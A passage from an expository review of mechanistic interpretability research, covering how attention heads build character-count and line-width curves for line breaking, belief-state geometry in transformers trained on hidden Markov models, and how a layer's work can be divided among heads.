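Attention heads build most of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads' outputs affect the count representation four times as much as the MLPs' outputs do, so they left the MLPs out of their analysis. They identified five important heads in layer 0, the first layer. As the count grows, the average output of each head moves nearly along a ray, but the sum of these outputs follows a curve.

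Two hypothetical heads show how straight lines can add up to a bend. The first writes along a direction u, in an amount that grows until the 50th character in a line of text and then stays the same. The second writes nothing until the 50th character, then a growing amount along a perpendicular direction v. In (u, v) coordinates, their sum is (30, 0) at 30 characters, (50, 0) at 50 and (50, 30) at 80, so it turns a corner even though each head's output follows a straight line. With more heads and more gradual changes, the corner becomes a smooth curve. The bend depends on the heads responding to different parts of the line of text. If both outputs grew steadily from the first character, their sum would follow a straight line too.

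These different responses come from how the real heads attend to the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues describe one head, L0H1, whose QK circuit makes it attend to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line. After that, the head spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. The amount of attention on the line break therefore depends on how many tokens the line has so far.

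The OV circuit converts this into a character count. When the head attends to the line break, it writes a vector that favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, because the line can have only about three tokens at that point, or about 15 characters on average. When the line break gets no attention, the head's default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces. It then adjusts this estimate for the length of the tokens it attends to, shifting towards 10 to 35 if they have fewer than four characters and towards higher counts if they have five or more. When the head divides its attention between the line break and other tokens, its output mixes the two estimates.

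Other counting heads work similarly over different ranges. An average token has about four characters, so if a head attends to the line break for s tokens and then spreads its attention over up to r tokens, its estimate is about 4s characters while it attends to the line break and about 4(s + r) when it spreads its attention. Once a line is well past L0H1's range, that head gives much the same estimate at 15 tokens as at 25, so the model needs heads with a longer range.

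The five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads in layer 1 estimate the count from token lengths too, but they can also read the rough count that layer 0 has written. Each layer 1 head outputs a curve on its own, and these heads refine the estimate.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a layer 0 head could not have written such a curve by itself. Because a head averages the vectors it attends to, shifting its attention from one position to another moves its output along a straight segment. W_OV is linear, so it can stretch or rotate that segment but can't bend it. A head can output a curve if its inputs already lie on one, as they do in layer 1.

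A head that divides its attention among three positions with different value vectors can output any point in the triangle between them, so its output can trace a curve. The argument that a single head can only trace a straight line is therefore a little too strong as a general rule. It fits the counting heads because they mostly shift attention between the line break and ordinary tokens, and their measured outputs are nearly straight.

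A single head could still count characters along a ray. In a construction that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the head gives every token since the line break the same small attention weight, say 0.05, and gives the line break the rest. The line break's value vector is zero, and each other token's value vector is proportional to its number of characters. For lines of up to 20 tokens, the head's output is then exactly proportional to the character count. The model needs several heads to count over a long range and to put the result in a form that later heads can use.

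The model appears to measure the width of earlier lines in much the same way, by counting the characters between line breaks. It uses a partly different set of heads for this, including the line-width head that also links the parts of years and long words. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

### How boundary heads compare two curves

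By this point the model has two curves, one for the character count at the current token and one for the line width at the last line break. It computes how far apart the two numbers are using what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, which attend from the current token to the last line break when the line is nearly full.

A separate probe was trained for each possible count and each possible width. In the residual stream, the probe direction for a count of i is most similar to the direction for a width of i, but the similarity is weak, with a maximum cosine of about 0.25. Multiplying the count directions by a boundary head's query matrix and the width directions by its key matrix raises the maximum to about 1, and each count then matches a width slightly larger than itself. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

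A circle, which is simpler than the real curve, shows why this works at any width. Suppose each character moves a point 2 degrees around the circle, for counts and widths alike. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If the query matrix rotates every count by 16 degrees, these two points coincide and their dot product is 1. A count of 112 and a width of 120 also coincide, at 240 degrees. The head therefore gets its highest score whenever 8 characters remain, without storing anything about particular widths. With 30 characters remaining, the angle between the rotated count and the width is 44 degrees and the score falls to 0.72. Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, and the extra curvature lets the head distinguish counts more sharply.

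This would be impossible with a single dimension, because the dot product would just multiply the two numbers. A nearly full line, with 42 characters out of 50, would score 42 × 50 = 2,100, while a half-full line, with 60 characters out of 120, would score 7,200.

The curve must have a shape that lets one linear map slide the whole curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most tightly curved arrangements don't allow this. Curves built from sines and cosines do, and when the team fitted one to Haiku's character counts, it explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

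A boundary head's output has the same limitation as a counting head's: it lies almost on a straight line. As the line of text fills up, the output moves out along that straight line and then back. One head, labelled head 0, therefore writes nearly the same thing when 5 characters remain as when 17 do. Other boundary heads rotate the counts by different amounts, so they respond most strongly at other distances from the end. With invented numbers, head 0 might write 0.6 in both cases, while a second head, writing in another direction, writes 0.2 when 5 characters remain and 0.9 when 17 do. Together, the two heads give (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.9), which are easy to tell apart.

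In Haiku, three heads in one layer split up the range of characters remaining. The output of head 0 changes most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, that of head 1 between 10 and 20, and that of head 2 between 5 and 15. The three outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. Replacing the model's position on this curve changed its prediction on the "aluminum" prompt, as replacing the character count had. Gurnee and colleagues report that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted from the geometry that there had to be more.

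### Deciding whether the next word fits

The last step is to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, up to 15. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, which makes the comparison easy. With characters remaining as the first coordinate and word length as the second, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4), counting the space before each word. The line where the coordinates are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't.

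The separating plane found using the averages predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91. Given a random position where a line break comes next and a random one where it doesn't, the plane ranks the first higher 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku expects a different word from the one that follows, and others because the classifier uses only three dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues think that Haiku must also do something more complicated when the next word takes several tokens. They do not say which heads or MLPs put the two quantities into perpendicular subspaces, so their account of this step is almost entirely geometric.

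### What each account adds

The geometric account explains why the model needs three boundary heads that all attend to the last line break near the end of a line. In a list of heads and their jobs, the three would look like duplicates. The account also explains why one set of weights works for combinations of width and count that the model has never seen, and it identifies the layer's output as a position on a two-dimensional curve that none of the three heads writes alone.

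The head-level account, on the other hand, can be used to predict the model's mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the important counting heads do in other kinds of text. In records of code changes, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one instead attend to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model became worse at predicting the line break.

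They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely token. A few, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", disrupted the prediction substantially, and many of the disruptive pairs also drew attention away from the line break. This link between disruption and attention is only a correlation, but the shape of the curve gives no reason to expect "@@" to matter more than another pair. The explanation depends on which heads build the curve and what else those heads have learned to do.

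Gurnee and colleagues make a different comparison, between curves and features. If, say, ten count features interact with ten width features in a boundary head, a complete description has to list a hundred interactions. The geometric description replaces them with one rotation. Both descriptions may be true, but the first is needlessly complicated, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding it a "complexity tax". This is a reason not to stop at features, but it doesn't count against heads. The geometric description of the boundary still has to mention heads, because their weights perform the rotation.

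The geometric approach also requires knowing what to look for. To draw the curve, a researcher has to sort activations by character count, and so must already know that the model represents it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is straightforward for known continuous variables, but takes a lot of a researcher's time and becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale. They first tried to understand line breaking with only probes and patching, and made little progress because they were looking for a mixture of token position and line width that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also hadn't expected the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They learned which quantities to look for from the features, which an automated method finds without labels.

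Neither account explains why the work is split among these particular heads, when other divisions could have produced the same sum.

### Does it hold in other models?

The curve itself has appeared in several open models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied it in Llama-3.1-8B, where the character count lies on a helix-like shape in a low-dimensional subspace. To test whether improving the shape would improve the behaviour, they fine-tuned the model to move its activations towards an idealised version of the curve, without giving it the correct line-break positions. The model's average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct output. When there were five or more earlier lines from which to infer the line width, the two methods' errors were within about 0.4 characters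 of each other.

Copying the sharpened curve into the original model did not reproduce the improvement, which weakens the evidence that the curve drives the behaviour. Todd and colleagues give the details for a second task, with questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training on the geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the improved geometry into the original model raised it to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. The training had evidently also changed something important outside the subspace it targeted.

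In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked how the curve formed in a small transformer trained on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The curve appeared fairly suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the subspace had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape. This supports the causal claim, although the model was trained only to break lines, so its heads had few other uses.

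The broadest comparison is *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026), an informal write-up from the company T-Tech, so its details deserve less weight. It tested models from five families on text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78% of the line breaks, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters predicted 61% to 68%. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20%, even at the largest size. Pythia-410m, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 64%, so the difference probably depends more on training data than on size.

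Linear probes recovered the count with an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. In the models that did well, the averages formed smooth curves, but these were simpler than Haiku's, with three dimensions holding at least 94% of the variance. The count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, where Haiku builds it. In Gemma-2-9B, it was easiest to read in layer 11.

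However, if every line has the same 150-character limit, the number of characters so far also gives the number remaining, so the probes can't show whether a model has a character count, an estimate of the distance to the boundary, or both. Sinii and Balagansky also didn't analyse any heads.

Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined attention heads in a workshop paper, *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, which tests whether the same geometry appears for other ordered quantities. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, and studied how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number.

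The results were mixed. For bracket depth and table columns, one dimension accounted for more than 90% of the variance of the averages. Bassi and Tomar count this as a replication of the curve, but it means the averages lie close to a straight line. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stands apart, so the line may mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets". Indentation needed two or three dimensions. A number's order of magnitude needed four or five, and its values showed no clear order along them.

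They also measured how much each head rearranges these shapes. For every pair of values, they computed the distance between the two averages in the residual stream and again after applying the head's query matrix. Their twist score is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The high-scoring Qwen heads kept the indentation levels in order. For numbers, Qwen's highest score was 0.72, but the heads scrambled the order. No head in any model was among the twenty strongest for all four tasks.

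Replacing the three main dimensions of a shape made a probe much worse at reading the quantity, while replacing random dimensions usually made almost no difference. Bassi and Tomar note that this shows where the information is, but not whether the model's output depends on it. They found features that tile a shape in the Gemma models, but could not look for them in Qwen3-4B because no suitable dictionary existed for it. They found strong twisting only in Qwen3-4B.

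The twist score also doesn't measure what a boundary head does in Haiku. Rotating a shape doesn't change the distances within it, so a head that only rotated the shape would score 0. The score is computed only from queries, whereas a boundary head aligns the queries for one quantity with the keys for another. So neither a high score in Qwen3-4B nor a low score in the Gemma models shows whether the model has boundary heads.

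## Can a known geometry predict what the heads will do?

Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's curves by studying an existing model. If researchers design the process that generates the training data, they can instead start by calculating what an ideal predictor of that data would have to keep track of. This gives them a shape to expect in the activations, and they can then work out what the attention heads would have to do to build it. So far, this has worked best for a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial language with three tokens.

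### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves at random among a set of states and emits a token at each step. The probabilities of the next state and token depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

The most common example is the Mess3 process, which Marzen and Crutchfield described in 2017. It has three states, A, B and C, which are paired with the tokens 0, 1 and 2 respectively. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token paired with its current state with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the paired token 60% of the time.

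A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Before any tokens arrive, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 0, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because state A emits 0 three times as often as B or C.

Suppose the second token is 1. The process may have changed state since the first token, so the observer first updates the probability of A to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.48, and those of B and C to 0.26 each. The observer then multiplies these by each state's probability of emitting a 1 (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2), which gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Dividing by their total, 0.304, gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

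The same update works for any HMM. Let T^(z) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token z. If the row vector η is the current belief, the next one is

η′ = η T^(z) / (sum of the entries of η T^(z))

The three probabilities in a Mess3 belief sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Such a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is called a simplex. The beliefs for all possible sequences of tokens form a fractal, because each new token maps the whole pattern onto a distorted part of itself. This fractal is the belief-state geometry of the process, and we can calculate it from x and α without training a network.

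### Belief states in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained transformers contain this geometry. They trained a transformer to predict Mess3 tokens and recorded the final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, at every position of every possible input. They also calculated the correct belief for each vector, then used linear regression to fit a map from the 64 numbers to the belief's three probabilities.

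The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. A regression with 64 inputs might fit well by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data, and it worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation had the wrong label, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle. The error also fell during training, which wouldn't have happened if the architecture alone produced the pattern.

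Mess3 has a drawback as a test, though, because a linear probe can't distinguish a model that represents beliefs from one that represents just the predictions it was trained to make. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probability that the next token is 0 is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the current probability of state A, and the same formula holds for the other two tokens and their states, so the next-token probabilities form the same fractal as the beliefs on a smaller scale.

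For this reason Shai and colleagues also used a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between belief states in the transformer matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. So the model represented distinctions that are useful only later in the sequence. No single layer contained this geometry, and Shai and colleagues found it only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector.

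These experiments don't show how the transformer computes its beliefs, and Shai and colleagues say they had not tested whether it has a circuit for Bayesian updating. The task also doesn't require a network to use this geometry. They mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### What one attention layer can compute

The Bayesian update is recursive, so the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. An attention layer processes all positions at once, so a head in the first layer can't use the belief computed at the previous position. It can only add up vectors from the earlier tokens.

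Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the closest thing to a belief update would be under this restriction. Their proposal starts from the belief before any tokens and adds a separate correction for each token. The correction is the amount by which that token would change the belief about the current state if it were the only token the observer had seen:

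constrained belief at position d = Pr(S_d) + Σ_s [Pr(S_d | token at s) − Pr(S_d)]

Here S_d is the hidden state at position d, and the sum runs over all positions s up to d.

The tokens are again 0, 1, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. On its own, the 1 at the current position would give a belief of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so its correction is (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). The 0, one step back, would on its own give (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) at its own position and (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) one step later, so its correction is (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). Adding both corrections to (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) gives about (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). The full Bayesian answer was (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

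(The paper also writes the correction using a matrix whose rows are normalised separately, which gives shorter corrections in this example. Their directions, and the way they shrink with distance, stay the same.)

The two beliefs give similar predictions here. With the formula above, the probability that the next token is a 2 is 0.288 from the constrained belief and 0.298 from the full one. The gap can be larger on other sequences because adding corrections counts overlapping evidence more than once. During a long run of 0s, each 0 makes the next one less surprising, so an ideal observer learns less from each one. Its probability for A never exceeds 0.818, whereas the constrained belief in A rises to 0.926.

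### Why attention should decay with distance

The corrections have a useful property: as they age, they get smaller without changing direction. The entries of any correction (a, b, c) sum to zero, because it is the difference between two probability distributions. When the process takes a step, the first entry becomes

(1 − 2x)a + xb + xc = (1 − 2x)a − xa = (1 − 3x)a

since b + c = −a. The same happens to the other two entries, so a token n steps back contributes its original correction multiplied by (1 − 3x)^n. In mathematical terms, 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between hidden states. At x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55 per step, which is why the correction for A in the example went from 0.267 to 0.147.

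A single head can implement this easily. Its OV circuit can turn each token into a vector in the direction of that token's correction, and its QK circuit can multiply the attention weight by 0.55 with each step back. The weights sum to one, so in a long text they would be about 0.45 for the current token, then 0.248, 0.136, 0.075, 0.041 and so on. The OV vectors would have to be 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as long as the corrections to make up for the small weights.

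The weights can't follow this sequence exactly near the start of a text, where they have to sum to one over only a few positions. Piotrowski and colleagues derived a weaker condition, that the attention on an earlier token should be multiplied by 1 − 3x each time the destination moves one position further from it. The OV vectors and token embeddings then have to compensate for the remaining difference. All OV vectors for the same token should be parallel, but a vector should be shorter if the next position attends strongly to it. The token embeddings should lie along the same directions. If the current token's weight fits the same decay as the others, its embedding should have no component in the plane of the triangle, because the head already writes the full correction.

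To test this, they trained one-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream on about 15 million Mess3 tokens, one for each pair of x and α values. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention pattern depended mainly on distance and hardly at all on which tokens were present. The weights decayed at about the predicted rate, and their measured values were close to the predicted ones. The OV vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, in the directions of the triangle's corners, and the embeddings lay close to the centre. The first position's OV vectors were shorter than the others, as expected, because the second position attended strongly to the first.

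One prediction failed. The embeddings at the first two positions lay along the predicted axes but pointed the opposite way, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

They had also noticed the decay of roughly (1 − 3x)^n before they worked out the full theory, and it helped suggest the theory. So the theory explains the decay more than it predicted it. The more detailed relationships between attention weights, OV vectors and embeddings are better evidence, since a head could have the right decay without satisfying them.

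### The shape after attention and the shape after the MLP

After the attention layer, the activations form a fractal with the shape that the constrained formula predicts, which differs from the one that Shai and colleagues found at the end of the network. The MLP then stretches some regions and compresses others until the points lie close to the full Bayesian geometry.

This makes the attention layer much easier to understand than it would be from the final geometry alone. The head's output is a nearly complete calculation of the constrained beliefs, but it matches the full Bayesian beliefs poorly. Someone who compared it only with the full beliefs might conclude that the head does part of some unknown computation. The account of the MLP is much weaker, because Piotrowski and colleagues show where the points start and finish but have no formula for the map between them.

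Some of the activity also lies outside the triangle. In the model with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first two principal components account for 89% of the variance after attention and 77% after the MLP, which is the most any plane could account for. Three components account for over 98% in both cases, but beliefs over three states need only two dimensions.

### When one head is not enough

The argument for a single head assumes that 1 − 3x is positive. If x is above 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay. At x = 0.45, it stays only 10% of the time. A 0 then suggests that the process is in A now but will probably have left by the next step, so the correction changes sign at each step, with a factor of 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35.

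| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor at x = 0.15 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.303 | 0.166 | 0.092 |
| Factor at x = 0.45 | 1 | −0.350 | 0.123 | −0.043 | 0.015 |

A single head can't produce the second row, because its attention weights can't be negative and a token's OV vector is the same for every later position. The head can point that vector towards the token's corner of the triangle or away from it, but it can't switch between the two as the distance grows.

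Two heads solve this problem. One attends to tokens an even number of steps back and writes their corrections in the original direction, while the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back and writes theirs in the opposite direction. Within each head, the weight on a token is multiplied by (−0.35)² = 0.1225 every two steps. Because this factor is positive, ordinary attention can produce these weights.

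A single head could still make some of the corrections. The residual stream already contains the current token's embedding, which can supply the positive correction at distance 0. The head could supply the negative corrections at distances 1 and 3, but not the positive correction of 0.123 at distance 2. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head models trained with x above 1/3 learned an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions. When they added a second head, the geometry closely matched the theory. The two heads had OV vectors pointing in opposite directions and attention patterns that alternated with distance. A single layer with two heads was enough to predict well at every setting they tried.

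This is the best example here of geometry predicting something about heads. The threshold of 1/3 follows from the data-generating process and the fact that attention weights can't be negative, so we can calculate it without looking inside a trained model. It also gives a reason for the second head, which a list of heads and their attention patterns would not.

The theory doesn't fully determine what each of the two heads does, because the belief depends only on the sum of what they write. For example, a token one step back has to contribute −0.35 times its original correction. The odd-distance head could write all of that, or it could write −0.45 while the even-distance head writes +0.10. The simplest solution is for one head to handle only even distances and the other only odd ones. Piotrowski and colleagues averaged the trained heads' attention over all sequences and found that it came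 close to this split.

More heads can produce the same sum in more ways. In a footnote, Piotrowski and colleagues say that the details of the correspondence no longer hold if the first layer has many heads. This seriously limits the method's use on language models, whose layers usually have at least a dozen.

### Where the formula fails

Piotrowski and colleagues report a close match between the constrained formula and the activations after attention when α is between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range, the shapes gradually diverge, although they remain broadly similar. The correction for a 0 is (α − 1/3) times (1, −1/2, −1/2), so for a given x, changing α only changes the size of the predicted fractal, or flips it when α is below 1/3. If the real shape changes with α, the head must be doing something that the formula leaves out and that depends on how informative the tokens are.

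The deviations may occur because simple addition becomes too inaccurate. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.8, a long run of 0s would bring the constrained belief in A to 1.37, which is too high for a probability. A head might be more accurate if its attention depended on the tokens, but Piotrowski and colleagues leave these deviations for future work.

The formula also fails for some very simple processes. In RRXOR, a single bit gives an observer no information about the hidden state at any later position. A 0 is equally likely to be the first random bit, the second random bit or the result of comparing them, so seeing it leaves the next state as uncertain as before. Every correction from an earlier token is therefore zero, and the formula predicts that attention contributes no information about the past. Yet the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on RRXOR did represent the beliefs. It must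 have combined tokens in a way that a sum of separate corrections can't capture, which is harder to trace because its geometry was spread across several layers.

Most of the analysis concerns one-layer models. In the ICML 2025 version of the paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend it to deeper models and report that later layers refine the result of the first attention layer. This fits with how the MLP refines it in the one-layer model. A head in a later layer can also read the beliefs that earlier layers wrote at other positions, so it doesn't have to work with one token at a time.

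### Is the head tracking beliefs at all?

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, interpret a similar network differently. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a three-state HMM and also found that attention concentrated on recent tokens. But they describe the model as a linear predictor with a finite window, which gives each recent token its own weights and adds up the results. They calculated the best such predictor for an eight-token window and found it nearly identical to the weights that turn the transformer's activations into predictions.

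The window account and the belief account may describe the same mechanism. The constrained belief is also a sum of one vector for each recent token, so it can also be described as a linear predictor. At x = 0.15, a token eight steps back contributes only 0.55⁸ ≈ 0.008 of its original correction, so cutting off the sum at eight tokens would hardly change it. The belief account is more specific about the weights, because it derives their rate of decay from the hidden states. The window account makes fewer assumptions and doesn't require the MLP to warp anything. One could distinguish them by looking at cases where the best linear predictor and the constrained belief require different rates of decay, or by testing whether the MLP's output is closer to the full Bayesian belief than any linear predictor could get.

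Training also may not end at the full Bayesian geometry. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained Mess3 transformers with four layers and one head per layer for much longer than Shai and colleagues had. Over 10 million training steps, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs more and more accurately. In the one run he continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error started to rise again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the model passed close to the Bayesian representation while approaching a slightly different one that a transformer of that size can produce. His simple mathematical model of the process reproduced the general pattern but not the measured values. If he is right, the Bayesian geometry is a good approximation to the learned one, and we should expect small mismatches between theory and heads even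 in the simplest models.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes heads in a deeper network that tracks the hidden states of HMMs. Ablating a single head in the first layer severely damaged the model's calibration, meaning how well the uncertainty in its predictions matched the correct uncertainty. No other head mattered nearly as much. The keys in that layer were nearly perpendicular for different tokens. Its attention patterns changed little late in training, while the values and the calibration kept improving. Attention in the last two layers mattered mostly for sequences longer than those in training. These differences between heads and layers are clear, but the evidence for them comes from ablation, not from a derivation like the one for the second head in Mess3.

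### Larger models and richer processes

Language models can also predict data from an HMM that they encounter for the first time in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, chosen because the models could learn to predict them well. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the residual stream with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

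Mess3 was one of their four families of HMMs, and it again had the drawback that a linear probe could not distinguish beliefs from next-token probabilities. In two of the other families, Wing and Strata, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the models represented more about the hidden states than they needed to predict the next token.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs by replacing the part of the activation that encoded the current belief with the part for a different one, at the last ten positions of the prompt. In the final third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions to those that the new belief implied, while inserting an arbitrary belief didn't. In earlier layers the change often failed to last, and later layers restored the original prediction, much as backup heads did after Wang and colleagues removed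 the name movers. A belief determines the next-token probabilities, so the inserted vector also carried those, and in the successful cases they might have changed the output, rather than the belief itself.

These experiments intervene on the residual stream after a whole layer, so they don't show which heads compute the beliefs. The derivation for Mess3 would also need a substantial addition before it could apply here. In the small transformer, training fixed the rate at which attention decays, because every sequence came from the same process. A language model given a new process in its prompt has to infer how quickly old tokens stop being informative and adjust its computation to match, which a head whose attention depends only on distance can't do.

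Dai and colleagues compared 12 pretrained language models with several algorithms for predicting HMMs, across 75 settings. No single algorithm matched the models' behaviour in all of them. In the activations, different settings seemed to involve different representations. Information about an algorithm could also be readable in an early layer without affecting the output. They chose to study what each layer computes rather than what each head does. If a model uses different methods for different processes, a derivation that assumes one method could at best predict what its heads do in some settings.

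Other studies have looked for belief geometry in more complicated processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) covers processes with several independent parts, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) covers two agents that respond to each other. In the two-agent case, a transformer's residual stream represented the beliefs about each agent linearly, and the transformer's predictions depended on these beliefs. The research group Simplex wrote in its July 2025 progress report that when the smallest description of the data uses the mathematics of quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities, networks learn that description.

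Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows the process that generated it, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs in advance. Researchers have to find the geometry in the model before they can ask which heads build it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for simplexes in pretrained language models using learned dictionaries of features. The method worked on a small model whose belief geometry was known. In the pretrained models, only one cluster of features passed both tests for a belief geometry. Its position in the simplex helped to predict the model's behaviour, and changing that position had the expected effect.

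## Does a computation determine how its work is divided among heads?

For Mess3 with x above 1/3, the belief geometry predicted that a layer would need a second head, but it didn't fully determine what each head writes. The same problem arises in any attention layer because later layers receive only the sum of what all the heads write. A task can therefore determine that sum without determining how the heads divide it.

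### Different heads, same sum

Suppose two heads attend over three tokens and have the same OV circuit, so both turn a given token into the same vector. One has the attention pattern (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the other has (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Together they give the three tokens' vectors a total weight of (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). Two heads that both use the pattern (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) give the same total, and so do heads with the patterns (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). (A softmax never outputs exactly 0, but it can come as close as we like.)

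All three pairs give the next layer the same vector, but their attention patterns would be described differently. With (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), one head seems to specialise in the first token while the other ignores it. With two copies of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), one head looks redundant, and a single head that wrote vectors twice as long could replace both.

This example covers only one input. If the attention patterns depend only on position, as they nearly do in the Mess3 models, the same exchange works for every text of that length. If they depend on the tokens, the new heads have to match the old total on every text, which is much harder.

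Some changes to the weights, such as a change of basis inside a head, leave the output the same for every input. The attention scores depend only on dot products between queries and keys, so we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible 64 by 64 matrix if we multiply the key matrix by the inverse transpose of that matrix. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this formula and a similar one for the value and output matrices. The change of basis affects neither the attention pattern nor the head's output, so it matters only when interpreting a single coordinate of a query or value.

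Splitting attention into heads leaves much less of this freedom than using a single large head. One head with 768-dimensional queries and keys would have 2 × 768² query and key weights, but its scores would depend only on their 768 by 768 product, so half of the weights would be redundant. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions, only 12 × 64² weights are redundant, or about 4%. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) makes this point more generally and notes that rotary position encoding, a widely used technique, removes some of the remaining freedom. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and most changes of basis would interfere with the rotation.

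We can also reorder a layer's heads without changing its output. Twelve heads have about 479 million possible orders, so we have no reason to expect head 3 of one network to resemble head 3 of another.

The last freedom matters more for anyone who wants to assign functions to heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that we can split a head into two heads with the same QK circuit, one with a share α of its OV weights and the other with the remaining 1 − α. We can also shift OV weights between any two heads that always share an attention pattern. If both attend to the same noun, one might copy its gender and the other whether it is singular or plural, or each might copy both at half strength, and no experiment on the layer's output could distinguish these cases.

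### Why heads are not an arbitrary basis

Heads are less arbitrary than the coordinates of the residual stream, which we can rotate freely. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) considers a layer with two heads of four dimensions each. If each dimension keeps its own query, key, value and output weights, the eight dimensions can be reordered in 40,320 ways. Only 1,152 of these keep each head's four dimensions together. The rest mix dimensions from different heads, which in general changes what the layer computes.

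The softmax is a large part of the reason. Suppose we removed it and used the raw scores as weights. If two heads give a source token scores of a₁ and a₂ and copy the vectors b₁ and b₂ from it, then

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

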